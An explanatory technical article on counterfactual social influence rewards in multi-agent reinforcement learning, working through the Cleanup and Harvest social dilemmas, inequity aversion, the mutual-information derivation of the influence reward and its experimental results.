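# Counterfactual social influence rewards in sequential social dilemmas

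## Cleanup, Harvest and the problem of selfish learners

Counterfactual social influence is an extra reward that a learning program earns for actions that change what other programs in its environment do. It belongs to multi-agent reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which several programs learn side by side by trial and error. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) introduced the reward in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* and tested it in two small video games, Cleanup and Harvest. Other researchers had already shown that ordinary learning programs play both games badly because each learns to increase only its own score.

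### Agents, policies and rewards

An agent is a program that, at each step, receives an observation, picks an action and collects a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule that turns an observation into a probability for each available action, and learning means adjusting the policy to increase the total reward over time. Later rewards count for less. Jaques and colleagues multiply a reward by 0.99 for every step of delay, so an apple 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as one collected now.

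Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, set up versions of Cleanup and Harvest in which five agents move around a grid and each observes only a window of 15 by 15 cells. This partial observation matters because an agent at the river may be unable to tell whether apples have appeared in the field. The agents choose among primitive actions such as stepping, turning and firing a beam, and no single action amounts to cooperating.

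The extrinsic reward is the reward the game itself gives. A designer can add an intrinsic reward, which is not part of the game's rules and serves only to steer learning. Researchers then judge the result by the extrinsic reward alone, usually by the collective reward, which is the sum of extrinsic rewards over all agents.

Training is independent when each agent adjusts its own network from its own observations and rewards. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) describe how each independent learner treats the others as part of the environment, which keeps changing as the others learn.

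Two training algorithms recur in this literature. The original influence experiments used A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), which trains a network to output both a policy and an estimate of future reward. A3C makes an action more likely when it leads to more reward than estimated, and it collects experience from many copies of the game running in parallel. PPO (proximal policy optimization) works on the same principle but limits how much a single update can change the policy.

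### Two measures of difference and dependence

The influence reward compares probability distributions, and for this it needs two quantities from information theory. The KL divergence measures how far one distribution, $P$, departs from another, $Q$:

$$D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The divergence between two distributions is zero when they are equal and positive otherwise. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and a man carries an umbrella on 90% of rainy days and 10% of dry ones. Over all days he carries it half the time. The divergence of his rainy-day habit from his overall habit is then $0.9\ln(0.9/0.5)+0.1\ln(0.1/0.5)$, or about 0.37. The order matters, because swapping the two distributions gives 0.51.

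Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, on average. Jaques and colleagues write it in a form that shows its tie to the KL divergence:

$$I(X;Y)=\sum_x p(x)\,D_{KL}\big(p(y\mid x)\,\|\,p(y)\big)$$

The mutual information between $X$ and $Y$ is the divergence of $Y$'s distribution given $X$ from $Y$'s overall distribution, averaged over the values of $X$. In the umbrella example, the divergence is 0.37 on both rainy and dry days, so the mutual information between weather and umbrella is also 0.37. If the man carried the umbrella every day, the mutual information would be zero, because an observer could learn nothing about the umbrella from the weather.

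### From the Prisoner's Dilemma to a game with many steps

In the Prisoner's Dilemma two players choose once, to cooperate or to defect. With the payoffs that Leibo and colleagues use, mutual cooperation pays each player 3 and mutual defection pays each 1, while a defector who meets a cooperator gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Write $R$ for the payoff of mutual cooperation, $P$ for mutual defection, $T$ for defecting against a cooperator and $S$ for cooperating with a defector. A game of this kind is a social dilemma when

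$$R>P,\qquad R>S,\qquad 2R>T+S,$$

and when, in addition, $T>R$ or $P>S$ or both. Leibo and colleagues call $T>R$ greed, because exploiting a cooperator beats cooperating with one, and $P>S$ fear, because defecting beats being exploited. The Prisoner's Dilemma has both.

They object to such games as models of real dilemmas because people overfish a lake through many actions, not one. Cooperation is a property of a whole course of behaviour, and an agent has to learn how to carry it out. So they define a sequential social dilemma as a game over many steps together with two separate sets of policies, one cooperative and one defecting. Researchers play policies from the two sets against each other, record the long-run payoffs, and check whether those payoffs satisfy the inequalities above. Sorting policies into the two sets takes some judgement, since cooperativeness comes in degrees and someone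 has to choose the cut-off.

The extra steps change the results in ways a payoff table can't show. Leibo and colleagues built two such games, one about gathering apples and one about hunting in pairs, and both could produce the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Giving the agents larger neural networks led to more defection in the gathering game and less in the hunting game. The hard skill in the gathering game is aiming a beam at a rival, which is how an agent defects, while the hard skill in the hunting game is moving together, which is how agents cooperate there.

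### The rules of the two games

Both games pay 1 for every apple an agent collects, and nothing else in either game earns a positive reward.

Cleanup is a public goods game: somebody has to bear a cost to provide something that everyone uses. Apples grow in a field, and a river some distance away supplies it. Waste builds up in the river, appearing with probability 0.5 at each step until it covers 40% of the water. The more waste there is, the more slowly apples grow, and at saturation they stop. Each episode opens with the river just past that point, so nobody earns anything until somebody goes and cleans, which an agent does by firing a cleaning beam at the waste. An agent at the river is not picking apples. (The supplement to *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* gives the chance of a new apple as 0.125 times the level of waste, which would make a dirty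 river more fertile than a clean one. It looks like a misprint, since the main text has growth falling as waste rises.)

Harvest is a commons game in which agents are tempted to take too much. The chance that an apple grows on an empty spot depends on how many apples remain within two cells of it. With three or more nearby, the chance is 0.05 per step, so the spot refills after 20 steps on average. With two it is 0.02, and with one it is 0.005, an average wait of 200 steps in an episode that lasts 1,000. With none nearby the chance is zero, so a patch that the agents strip bare stays bare until the episode ends.

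Agents in both games also have a fining beam. A hit reduces the user's reward by 1 and the target's by 50. Hughes and colleagues deduct nothing for a miss, whereas Jaques and colleagues describe the 1 as a penalty for firing. The fines reduce the collective reward, so a group that fines its members often can save its apples and still score poorly.

### Why defection pays

A two-by-two payoff table can't represent a game with five players, so Hughes and colleagues use a Schelling diagram. It plots one player's payoff against the number of other players who cooperate, with one line for when that player cooperates and another for when it defects.

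A made-up version of Cleanup with five players shows how to read a Schelling diagram. Each cleaner adds two apples to everybody's harvest, including its own, but loses five apples' worth of picking time. Cleaning therefore leaves a player 3 apples worse off whatever the others do, so the defection line is always 3 above the cooperation line. But both lines slope upwards, because everyone gains when more of the others clean. If nobody cleans, everyone gets 0, and if all five clean, everyone gets 5. A player who looks only at the gap between the lines defects, and a group of such players ends up at the left end of the defection line, where everyone gets 0.

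The real games are too complicated for anyone to calculate these lines, so Hughes and colleagues trained agents to fill each role. In Harvest, they made cooperators by preventing some agents from picking in sparse areas. In Cleanup, they made free-riders by removing some agents' ability to clean, and gave the rest a small group reward. The resulting diagrams satisfied the conditions for a dilemma in both games. This is good evidence about these policies, but it does not cover every policy an agent might learn.

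Newer diagrams suggest that the two games tempt agents in different ways. In *SocialJax*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) rebuilt both games on different maps and averaged results over 30 episodes, using agents trained on a shared reward as cooperators and agents trained on their own reward as defectors. In their Cleanup, the motive to defect was greed. Apples grew only after at least three agents cleaned, and once enough did, another agent did best by staying in the field. In their open version of Harvest, the motive was fear. An agent did better by cooperating if all the others cooperated, but a single defector severely reduced everyone else's returns. On this evidence, an agent in Harvest needs some assurance that the others will cooperate, while an agent in Cleanup has a reason to free-ride even if they all do.

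Independent learners face two difficulties in these games, the incentive problem shown in the diagrams and temporal credit assignment, which means linking an action to consequences that arrive much later. In Cleanup, an agent gets no reward for clearing waste. The apples grow later, in another part of the map, and other agents may eat them. In Harvest, an agent that picks the last apple in a patch gets a reward of 1 immediately, while the loss of future apples is spread over hundreds of steps and five agents. Trial-and-error learning picks up the immediate reward before the delayed effects.

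Selfish learners can fail completely. Hughes and colleagues found that plain A3C agents reached no socially beneficial outcome in either game. Guo and colleagues, using PPO, recorded an average return of 0 in Cleanup when each agent learned from its own reward and 970 when all agents shared a common one. In open Harvest, the returns were 67 and 420. PPO can therefore learn to do well in both games, and its poor results come from the selfish reward.

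Hughes and colleagues reject giving every agent the group's total reward, partly because this assumes away their question of how cooperation arises among individuals, and partly because it rewards lazy agents for work that others do. Results from Guo and colleagues support this position for Cleanup. Their best result there was 1,780, well above the result for full sharing, and came when an apple eaten by another agent counted half as much as one's own. In Harvest, however, full sharing did best.

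People do not always solve Cleanup either. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*, McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021) had 120 people play it in groups of five. Players could fine one another 40, losing 4 themselves each time. Groups whose members could recognise one another took turns cleaning the river and did well, while anonymous groups cleaned significantly less and earned less. Concern for reputation, which is not part of the game's payoffs, seems to have led people to cooperate.

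### Inequity aversion

Hughes and colleagues took their remedy from behavioural economics. In 1999 Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt had proposed that many people dislike unequal outcomes, whether they come out behind or ahead, and Hughes and colleagues turned this into an intrinsic reward. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, write the reward that agent $i$ receives at step $t$, in a group of $N$, as

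$$r_i^t-\frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(e_j^t-e_i^t,0)-\frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(e_i^t-e_j^t,0).$$

Here $r_i^t$ is the extrinsic reward and $e_i^t$ is a running total of agent $i$'s recent rewards, in which older rewards gradually fade. The running total is necessary because apples arrive at different moments. Without it, an agent that had just eaten would count as rich for one step and poor the next. The $\alpha$ term penalises an agent for being behind, which Hughes and colleagues loosely call envy, and the $\beta$ term penalises it for being ahead, which they call guilt.

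Their best settings, $\alpha=5$ and $\beta=0.05$, weight envy far more heavily than guilt. If one agent has a running total of 10 and the other four have 4 each, the rich agent loses 0.3 per step to guilt, while each poorer agent loses 7.5 per step to envy, more than it could pick in that time. A poorer agent that hits the rich one with the fining beam loses 1, but the hit takes 50 off the rich agent's total and removes the envy penalty.

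That arithmetic partly explains the results, which differed by game. Guilt worked in Cleanup, where two agents in groups of five guilty agents came to clean steadily, since the quickest way for an agent to stop being ahead was to make apples grow for the others. Envy did not help there, because a fine does not make cleaning more attractive. In Harvest, envy worked better. A single envious agent out of five could fine the overpickers and keep the apples growing, although the fines caused a large loss. Guilt brought only a small improvement in that game.

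Hughes and colleagues argue that the penalty works because it arrives at the moment of defection, long before the damage reduces the apple harvest. When they delivered the same penalty late, the benefit disappeared, which makes timing a more convincing explanation than a general preference for fairness. They also report that guilty agents are easy to exploit, so guilt works only when nearly every agent in the population has it.

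The formula also requires each agent to know every other player's running total at every step, and Hughes and colleagues supply these totals as part of the observation. Jaques and colleagues consider this unrealistic, because agents that different people build and train separately would not normally have access to each other's rewards.

Rewards can also mislead when agents are not alike. Demir and colleagues give the example of two prisoners, one of whom has an earlier conviction that adds five years to any sentence. If he betrays a partner who stays silent, he serves five years and the partner serves three. Inequity aversion would treat the betrayed partner as being ahead and penalise him for it. Demir and colleagues correct for this by judging each agent against its own range of possible rewards. They also built a version that uses only local information, and it performed as well as the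 one with full access, so a fairness reward can work without the other agents' totals. That result came some eight years later.

In 2018 Jaques and colleagues dropped the comparison of rewards. Their agents earn intrinsic reward for influencing other agents' actions, and they do not need access to one another's rewards.

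## How the influence reward is computed

The influence reward compares two versions of another agent's policy, one that takes account of what the influencer has just done and one that averages over everything the influencer might have done. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Intrinsic Social Motivation via Causal Influence in Multi-Agent RL*, an early draft of their work, add this reward to the one from the game. In the notation of the finished paper, which Jaques and colleagues published at a conference in 2019, agent $k$ receives at step $t$

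$$r_t^k=\alpha e_t^k+\beta c_t^k.$$

Here $e_t^k$ is the extrinsic reward, $c_t^k$ is the influence reward, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights that the researchers choose. With $\beta=0$ the agent is an ordinary selfish learner. During training, $\beta$ increases linearly to its final value. Jaques and colleagues call the simplest version of the method basic influence. It rewards an agent for the effect of its ordinary actions on others within the same step. In its best runs, the final $\beta$ was 0.146 in Cleanup and 0.224 in Harvest. One later version rewards the effect of messages, and another estimates influence with a learned model.

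### From two policies to one number

In the basic version the influencer acts first, and its action becomes an extra input to the other agent's network, next to that agent's observation. To find the influence of agent $k$ on agent $j$, the training program does the following:

1. It records agent $j$'s action probabilities given the action that agent $k$ took. This is the conditional policy.
2. It puts each of agent $k$'s possible actions in that action's place, leaves the other inputs alone and runs agent $j$'s network again.
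3. It averages the resulting policies, weighting each by the probability of agent $k$ taking that action. This is the marginal policy.
4. It computes the KL divergence of the conditional policy from the marginal policy.

The program repeats these steps for every other agent and adds the results. If $z_t^j$ stands for everything else that enters agent $j$'s decision, the whole calculation is

$$c_t^k=\sum_{j\neq k}D_{KL}\Big[p(a_t^j\mid a_t^k,z_t^j)\,\Big\|\,\sum_{\tilde a}p(a_t^j\mid \tilde a,z_t^j)\,p(\tilde a\mid z_t^j)\Big],$$

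where $\tilde a$ runs over all of agent $k$'s actions, including the one it took.

The marginal policy is a mixture of the other agent's responses to an influencer that is present. Jaques and colleagues loosely describe it as the other agent's policy if the influencer were not considered, but an agent trained without an influencer might behave quite differently.

### A worked example

Suppose the influencer moves with probability 0.2 and stays where it is with probability 0.8. The other agent can go up or down. It goes up with probability 0.9 if the influencer has moved and 0.2 if the influencer has stayed. Its marginal probability of going up is therefore

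$$0.2\times0.9+0.8\times0.2=0.34.$$

If the influencer moves, it earns

$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.34}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.66}\approx0.69,$$

and if it stays, it earns

$$0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.34}+0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.66}\approx0.05.$$

The units are nats, which are what natural logarithms give. On average the influencer earns $0.2\times0.69+0.8\times0.05$, or about 0.18 per step.

The influence reward for moving is about fourteen times the reward for staying because the influencer moves less often. Since the influencer usually stays, the other agent's marginal policy is close to that agent's response to staying, and the small difference between them gives a small reward. The table varies only how often the influencer takes each action and keeps the other agent's responses fixed.

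| Probability of moving | Marginal probability of up | Reward for moving | Reward for staying | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.34 | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| 0.9 | 0.83 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0 | – | 0 |

An influencer that always moves earns no influence reward, because the other agent's marginal policy is then identical to its conditional policy. Likewise, an agent in Cleanup that cleaned the river at every step would get no influence reward, even if every apple the other agents ate depended on its cleaning, because it would have zero probability of taking any other action.

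An action's probability limits how much influence reward it can earn. The marginal policy includes the response to action $a$ with weight $p(a)$, so the ratio inside the logarithm is at most $1/p(a)$, and the reward from one influencee is at most $\ln(1/p(a))$. This limit is 1.61 for an action with probability 0.2 and 0.22 for one with probability 0.8. A rare action can still earn a small reward or none. For example, if the influencer had a third action that it seldom took, and the other agent then went up with probability 0.34, the same as its average, that action would earn exactly zero.

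The number of influencees matters too. If four agents all responded as the one in the example does, a move would earn 2.75.

### Why the average is the mutual information

The average reward of 0.18 in the example is also the mutual information between the two agents' actions. To see that this holds in general, fix the situation $z$, and write $a$ for the influencer's action and $b$ for the other agent's. The expected influence reward from this one influencee is

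$$
\begin{aligned}
\sum_a p(a\mid z)\,D_{KL}\big[p(b\mid a,z)\,\|\,p(b\mid z)\big]
&=\sum_a p(a\mid z)\sum_b p(b\mid a,z)\log\frac{p(b\mid a,z)}{p(b\mid z)}\\
&=\sum_{a,b}p(a,b\mid z)\log\frac{p(a,b\mid z)}{p(a\mid z)\,p(b\mid z)}\\
&=I(a;b\mid z).
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line is the KL divergence written out. The second line multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by $p(a\mid z)$ and replaces $p(a\mid z)\,p(b\mid a,z)$ with the joint probability $p(a,b\mid z)$. The result is the definition of mutual information. Since the agents sample their actions from their policies as they play, the average reward over many episodes estimates the mutual information.

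Mutual information measures a reduction in uncertainty, so average influence is high when the other agent's action is hard to predict in advance but easy to predict once the influencer's action is known. If the other agent does the same thing whatever happens, the influencer receives no influence reward.

With several influencees, the expected reward is the sum of the mutual information between the influencer's action and each influencee's action. This sum can exceed the mutual information between the influencer's action and the influencees' joint action, because two agents that respond in the same way count twice. The reward therefore favours actions that many agents respond to.

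The proof concerns an average under given policies, so it does not show that a trained agent will maximise mutual information. Jaques and colleagues say that outcome depends on the learning dynamics. The influencer is also learning to collect apples, and the other agent keeps changing its responses.

### Paying for the action instead of the average

Jaques and colleagues reward the influencer with the divergence for the action it took, 0.69 or 0.05 in this example, rather than with the mutual information, which would be 0.18 for either action. They defend this choice partly because mutual information is symmetric, so it has the same value whichever agent is influencing the other, whereas the divergence for a single action measures the effect of that action. This reason is weak in the basic version, where the order of moves already determines which agent can influence the other.

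Their better reason is credit assignment. They expect an agent to learn more easily which of its actions influence others if each action has its own reward. A flat reward of 0.18 would give the influencer no immediate reason to move rather than stay. The influencer could still learn to seek situations where average influence is high, but it would not learn how to act in them.

A little calculus makes the argument stronger than the one Jaques and colleagues give. Hold the other agent's responses constant and ask how the mutual information changes as the influencer makes action $a$ more likely. The derivative is

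$$\frac{\partial I}{\partial p(a\mid z)}=D_{KL}\big[p(b\mid a,z)\,\|\,p(b\mid z)\big]-1.$$

The probabilities must add up to one, so raising one means lowering another, and the $-1$ cancels, leaving the influence reward for each action. For a single decision, a learner that treats these rewards as ordinary rewards and follows their gradient therefore also follows the gradient of the mutual information. In the example, each 0.01 of probability that the influencer shifts from staying to moving raises the mutual information by about 0.0064, which is 0.01 times the difference between 0.69 and 0.05.

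The gap between the two actions' rewards narrows as the influencer moves more often. If it received only the influence reward and the other agent's responses stayed the same, it would settle at moving about 52% of the time, where both actions earn 0.28. An action's influence reward falls toward zero as the agent takes it more often, so the reward discourages fixed habits.

### Influence and empowerment

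Jaques and colleagues call their reward a social form of empowerment, an idea that Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005 for a single agent in its surroundings. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, define it as the largest mutual information that the agent could achieve between its action $A_t$ and what its sensors register at the next step, $S_{t+1}$:

$$\mathfrak{E}=\max_{p(a_t)}I(S_{t+1};A_t).$$

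Information theorists call this maximum the channel capacity, the most information that a noisy channel can reliably carry. Empowerment is high where an agent has many distinguishable options. Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, compare it to a goalkeeper who waits in the middle of the goal for a penalty, where he can reach either side.

Because empowerment takes a maximum, it measures how an agent could affect the world and ignores what the agent actually does, as Salge and colleagues explain. The influencer in the example has an empowerment of 0.28 over the other agent's action, which is the most it could achieve by choosing its action probabilities well. With its actual probabilities it achieves 0.18. If it always stayed, its empowerment would still be 0.28, but its influence reward would drop to zero. An agent that seeks empowerment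 goes to places where it has options and may then leave them unused, whereas an influencer has to keep using them to get its reward. Jaques and colleagues omit the maximum when they describe empowerment as high mutual information between an agent's actions and its future state.

Jung and colleagues give an example in which the two measures differ widely. An agent has 100 actions, of which 99 lead to the same outcome and the hundredth leads to a different one. If the agent picks each action with equal probability, the mutual information is only about 0.05 nats, but its empowerment is $\ln 2$, or 0.69, because it can choose between two outcomes. If the outcome were another agent's response, an influencer that picked evenly would earn $\ln100$, or 4.6, for the hundredth action and 0.01 for each of the others, so it would learn to use the hundredth action more. With no other reward, it would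 end up using that action half the time, even if the other agent's response benefited nobody.

The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, the standard method for computing empowerment, computes the influence reward as one of its steps. It starts from some set of action probabilities and updates them repeatedly. *Parameter Estimation of Mutual Information Maximized Channels* (2026) gives the update, which multiplies each probability by the exponential of that action's divergence term and rescales the results to sum to one. In the example, one round raises the probability of moving from 0.2 to 0.32, and further rounds raise it to 0.52. When the algorithm converges, the probabilities satisfy the conditions for maximum mutual information.

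An empowerment calculation treats each state as an independent problem and needs no information from neighbouring states, as *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) makes explicit. The influence reward, by contrast, enters an ordinary learning algorithm that adds up rewards over time. An influencer may therefore give up some influence now to reach a position where it will have more, or give up influence altogether to collect apples.

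Jaques and colleagues cite earlier work by Guckelsberger and colleagues that extended empowerment to a second player. It used computer-controlled opponents that sought high mutual information between their own actions and a human player's future state. The researchers computed their measures directly in simple grid worlds, without learning. The opponents tended to stay near the player, which shows that an agent can score well on a measure of influence just by standing in the way.

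### Other ways to measure the difference

The influence reward can compare the conditional and marginal policies using the KL divergence or other measures. For the basic version, the best run in Cleanup used the Jensen–Shannon divergence and the best run in Harvest used pointwise mutual information. For the versions with messages and with a learned model, the KL divergence worked best in both games.

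To compute the Jensen–Shannon divergence, one takes the midpoint of the two distributions, finds the KL divergence of each from that midpoint, and averages the two numbers:

$$D_{JS}(P,Q)=\tfrac12D_{KL}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12D_{KL}(Q\,\|\,M),\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q).$$

The order of $P$ and $Q$ makes no difference, and the result never exceeds $\ln2$, so even a very rare action cannot produce a huge reward. In the example, this measure gives 0.181 for moving and 0.013 for staying. Their weighted average is 0.046, well below the mutual information of 0.176. The proof above does not apply to this measure, so the link to mutual information does not strictly hold for the best basic run in Cleanup, which used it.

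If an apple keeps its full value of 1 and influence has its Cleanup weight of 0.146, the influencer in the example would have to move about 38 times to get as much reward from one influencee as one apple gives.

Pointwise mutual information looks at the action the other agent actually took:

$$\log\frac{p(a^j\mid a^k,z)}{p(a^j\mid z)}.$$

If the influencer moves and the other agent goes up, this is 0.97. If the other agent goes down instead, it is $-1.89$, so the influencer gets a negative reward whenever the other agent does something that the influencer's action had made less likely. Averaging over the other agent's possible actions gives the KL divergence again, and the overall average is still the mutual information. The reward is noisier, however, because a single action by the other agent now determines whether the influencer gains or loses.

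Jaques and colleagues report that the influence reward is robust to the choice of measure, but they list only the best settings from a random search that varied the learning rate, the influence weight and other settings at the same time. Such a search can show that each measure can produce good results, but not how much the choice of measure affects them.

### What makes the influence causal

Two agents can act alike without either influencing the other. If both see apples appear in the field, both may turn towards it, and a researcher with only a record of their actions might conclude that one was following the other. The influence reward avoids this mistake because its computation changes only the influencer's action and holds the other agent's remaining inputs constant. In the basic version, those inputs are the other agent's observation and its memory, the internal state its network carries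 from one step to the next. Any difference in the other agent's policy must therefore come from the influencer's action.

Jaques and colleagues distinguish this calculation from an estimate of the general effect of one variable on another. A general effect is an average over situations, while a counterfactual asks what would have happened in a single situation that actually occurred had one thing been different. The average can hide influence within individual situations. Suppose that in half of all situations the other agent responds as in the example, and in the other half it does the reverse, going up with probability 0.1 after a move and 0.8 after a stay. Over all situations it goes up half the time whatever the influencer does, so the average effect is zero, yet the influence reward for moving is 0.69 in every situation.

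Counterfactuals are usually hard to establish because nobody can replay an event with one detail changed, and some of the relevant circumstances are generally unknown. Here the researchers have the other agent's network and all its stored inputs, so they can run it again with a different action and calculate exactly how that network would have responded.

The calculation is exact only for the current step. The influencer's earlier actions are already in the other agent's memory, which the calculation keeps unchanged. An influencer whose action leads another agent to visit the river ten steps later earns no influence reward for the visit itself.

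Jaques and colleagues weight the marginal policy by the influencer's action probabilities given what the *other* agent has observed and remembers, whereas the influencer's own network outputs probabilities given what the influencer has observed. The two differ when the influencer has private information. Suppose it moves whenever it sees apples and stays otherwise, and it sees apples a fifth of the time. To an agent that can't see the field, the influencer moves with probability 0.2, and with the responses in the example, it gets a reward of 0.69 for moving. But the influencer was certain to move once it saw the apples, so with weights from its own network it would get no reward. Weights based on the other agent's knowledge can thus reward the influencer for revealing what it has seen, while weights from its own network reward it only for actions that its observations don't already determine.

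### What the basic version requires

The influencer has to choose first because the influencee responds within the same step. Two agents can't each wait for the other's action, so Jaques and colleagues divide the agents into separate groups of influencers and influencees, and all the influencers act before any influencee does. With five agents, there can be one to four influencers. An influencer gets no influence reward from other influencers, because they haven't seen its action when they choose their own.

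The influencee receives the influencer's action directly as an input, even when the influencer is outside its field of view, and the influencer is rewarded for influence in those cases too. Jaques and colleagues also tried rewarding the influencee for being influenced. They say that this sometimes helped, and the best basic run in Cleanup included it. In that run, the influencee had its own incentive to respond, so the influencer did not have to produce the influence alone.

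The basic version also relies on centralised training, in which one program has access to all the networks. Computing an agent's reward requires the other agents' complete policies, observations and memories, which separately built agents would be no more likely to share than their rewards. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that centralised training is less realistic than independent training, and their version with a learned model removes the need for it. Both later versions let every agent influence every other by measuring the effect at the next time step.

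### The claim about noisy learning

Jaques and colleagues also argue that influence can help agents learn by making their actions depend on one another, which reduces noise in the policy gradient. A3C improves a policy by following this gradient, an estimate from sampled play of how each change to the network would affect future reward. The estimate is noisy, and more so with more agents, because an agent's reward depends on what all the others happen to do. They reason that the variance of an agent's gradients given the others' actions is no larger than the variance without that knowledge.

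On average, the inequality is correct. For any quantity $G$ and any other agent's action $A$,

$$\mathrm{Var}(G)=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(G\mid A)\big]+\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[G\mid A]\big),$$

and since the last term cannot be negative, the average conditional variance cannot exceed the total. But this is true of all agents, including those that ignore one another. It compares two variances under the same policies, while the claim is about what happens when the influence reward changes the policies.

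Greater dependence between agents' actions can increase the total variance. Suppose two agents each choose $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability and both receive the sum. If they choose independently, the variance of the sum is 2 overall and 1 once the first agent's choice is known. If the second agent always copies the first, the sum is either $+2$ or $-2$, so the variance is 4 overall and 0 once the first choice is known. A learner benefits from the lower variance given the other agent's action only if its updates use that action, for instance when estimating future reward. Influencees receive that action as an input and could do this. Influencers choose before the others act, and the influence reward adds another fluctuating term to what they are trying to predict.

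The argument therefore does not establish the claim. Influence may reduce the variance of the gradients in some games and increase it in others. Measuring the variance with and without the reward would show which occurs in a given game, but Jaques and colleagues do not report this measurement.

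## Influence through actions, and signalling by movement

Jaques and colleagues first tested the basic version of the reward, in which influencers act before the others. They put five agents into Cleanup or Harvest and made one to four of them influencers. In both games, the groups with the influence reward finished with a little over twice the collective reward of ordinary A3C agents, but some of that gain came from letting agents see one another's actions.

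### The visible actions baseline

The basic version adds the influence reward to plain A3C and also provides the influencers' actions as an input. The extra input could help on its own. For example, an agent waiting in the apple field of Cleanup would benefit from knowing that another agent, out of its sight, has just fired a cleaning beam at the river.

To separate the two effects, Jaques and colleagues trained a third group, the visible actions baseline. Its agents have the same networks and order of moves as the influence group, and some see the others' actions before choosing their own. But the influence weight $\beta$ is zero, so no agent is rewarded for influencing another.

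In both Cleanup and Harvest, A3C did worst, visible actions did better, and influence did best. The extra information accounts for the first improvement, and the influence reward accounts for the second.

Comparison with the baseline doesn't show why the influence reward helps. The reward discourages fixed habits, and varied behaviour can speed up learning whether or not anyone responds to it. Jaques and colleagues partly addressed this by tuning an entropy bonus, a small reward for keeping a policy unpredictable, for every group, including the baseline. A fuller control would give influencers rewards of the same size at shuffled times, so that the rewards no longer matched any effect on others.

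### Settings of the best runs

Jaques and colleagues compared each group's best result from the random search over settings. The winning settings differed in more than the influence weight:

| Setting | Cleanup, visible actions | Cleanup, influence | Harvest, visible actions | Harvest, influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents that act first | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Agents that see those actions | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
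| Weight of the entropy bonus | 0.00176 | 0.000248 | 0.00184 | 0.00025 |
| Initial learning rate | 0.00126 | 0.00107 | 0.00215 | 0.00107 |
| Influencees also paid | no | yes | no | no |

In Cleanup, the two groups also differed in who saw whose actions. Four agents watched a single influencer in the influence group, while two agents watched three others in the baseline. The comparison is fair as a test of two tuned methods, but it does not isolate the effect of the reward. Doing so would require keeping the best influence settings and changing only $\beta$ to zero.

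The entropy bonus in the influence groups was about a seventh of the baseline's in both games, possibly because the influence reward already pushed those agents towards variety.

The influencees' extra reward further complicates the Cleanup result, because they could increase it by responding to the influencer in any consistent way, useful or not. In Harvest, the two influencees received only the game's own rewards, so they had no separate incentive to respond. The Harvest result is therefore better evidence that rewarding some agents for influence can improve the outcome for a group whose other members remain selfish.

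Jaques and colleagues discarded every Harvest run in which an agent never learned to collect apples. Such runs score very well even if the other four agents have learned no restraint, because four agents deplete the patches more slowly than five.

The influence reward was also quite small in the best Cleanup runs. Because the Jensen–Shannon divergence is bounded, an influencer could earn at most 0.10 per step from each influencee, or 0.40 from all four. Taking an apple within reach earned more than any influence could in that step, so influence mattered mainly when there were no apples to pick.

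The influence reward mattered least early in training, when its weight was still rising from zero. The increase is listed as lasting 140, apparently in millions of steps, which would be almost half of the 300 million training steps. This gave the agents time to learn to find and collect apples before the influence reward reached full weight. Jaques and colleagues note that the schedule can delay improvement in the influence groups, but they do not compare it with full weight from the start, so the schedule's contribution is unknown.

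### Opening the box

Cleanup and Harvest are complicated enough that it is hard to see what an influencer is rewarded for. Jaques and colleagues therefore built a simpler game, Box trapped, with two agents. One starts inside a closed box. The other is outside, with an endless supply of apples and a special action that opens the box.

Once training had settled, a plain A3C agent opened the box in 0% of trajectories (records of single runs of play). An agent with the influence reward opened it in 88%, usually within the first few steps. The plain agent had no incentive to open the box, because doing so takes a step it could spend on apples and freeing the other agent earns it no reward.

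Opening the box counts as influence because it changes what the trapped agent is likely to do. Suppose that, at some step, the outside agent opens the box with probability 0.05. The trapped agent heads for the exit with probability 0.9 if the box opens and 0.2 if it doesn't. Its marginal probability of heading for the exit is

$$0.05\times0.9+0.95\times0.2=0.235,$$

and the influence reward for opening, measured by the KL divergence, is

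$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.235}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.765}\approx1.0.$$

Any action that leaves the box shut earns an influence reward of about 0.004, because the trapped agent then acts almost exactly as it would on average. Jaques and colleagues plot a trajectory in which the other agent opens the box at the second step and its influence reward jumps at the same time.

The trapped agent also has to learn to leave the box. Until the box first opens, the agent has no experience of walking out to the apples and little reason to treat that action differently from any other. The outside agent presumably opens the box by accident a few times early in training. The trapped agent then learns to leave when it can, and the more reliably it leaves, the more reward the outside agent gets for letting it out.

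Predictable actions earn less influence reward, here as elsewhere. If the outside agent began opening the box with probability 0.8 at one particular step, and the trapped agent's responses stayed the same, the reward for opening at that step would fall from 1.0 to about 0.06. An agent that varies when it opens the box within the first few steps keeps more of the reward. Opening the box may also bring a longer-term gain, since a free agent with apples to chase has more decisions that the influencer could affect later.

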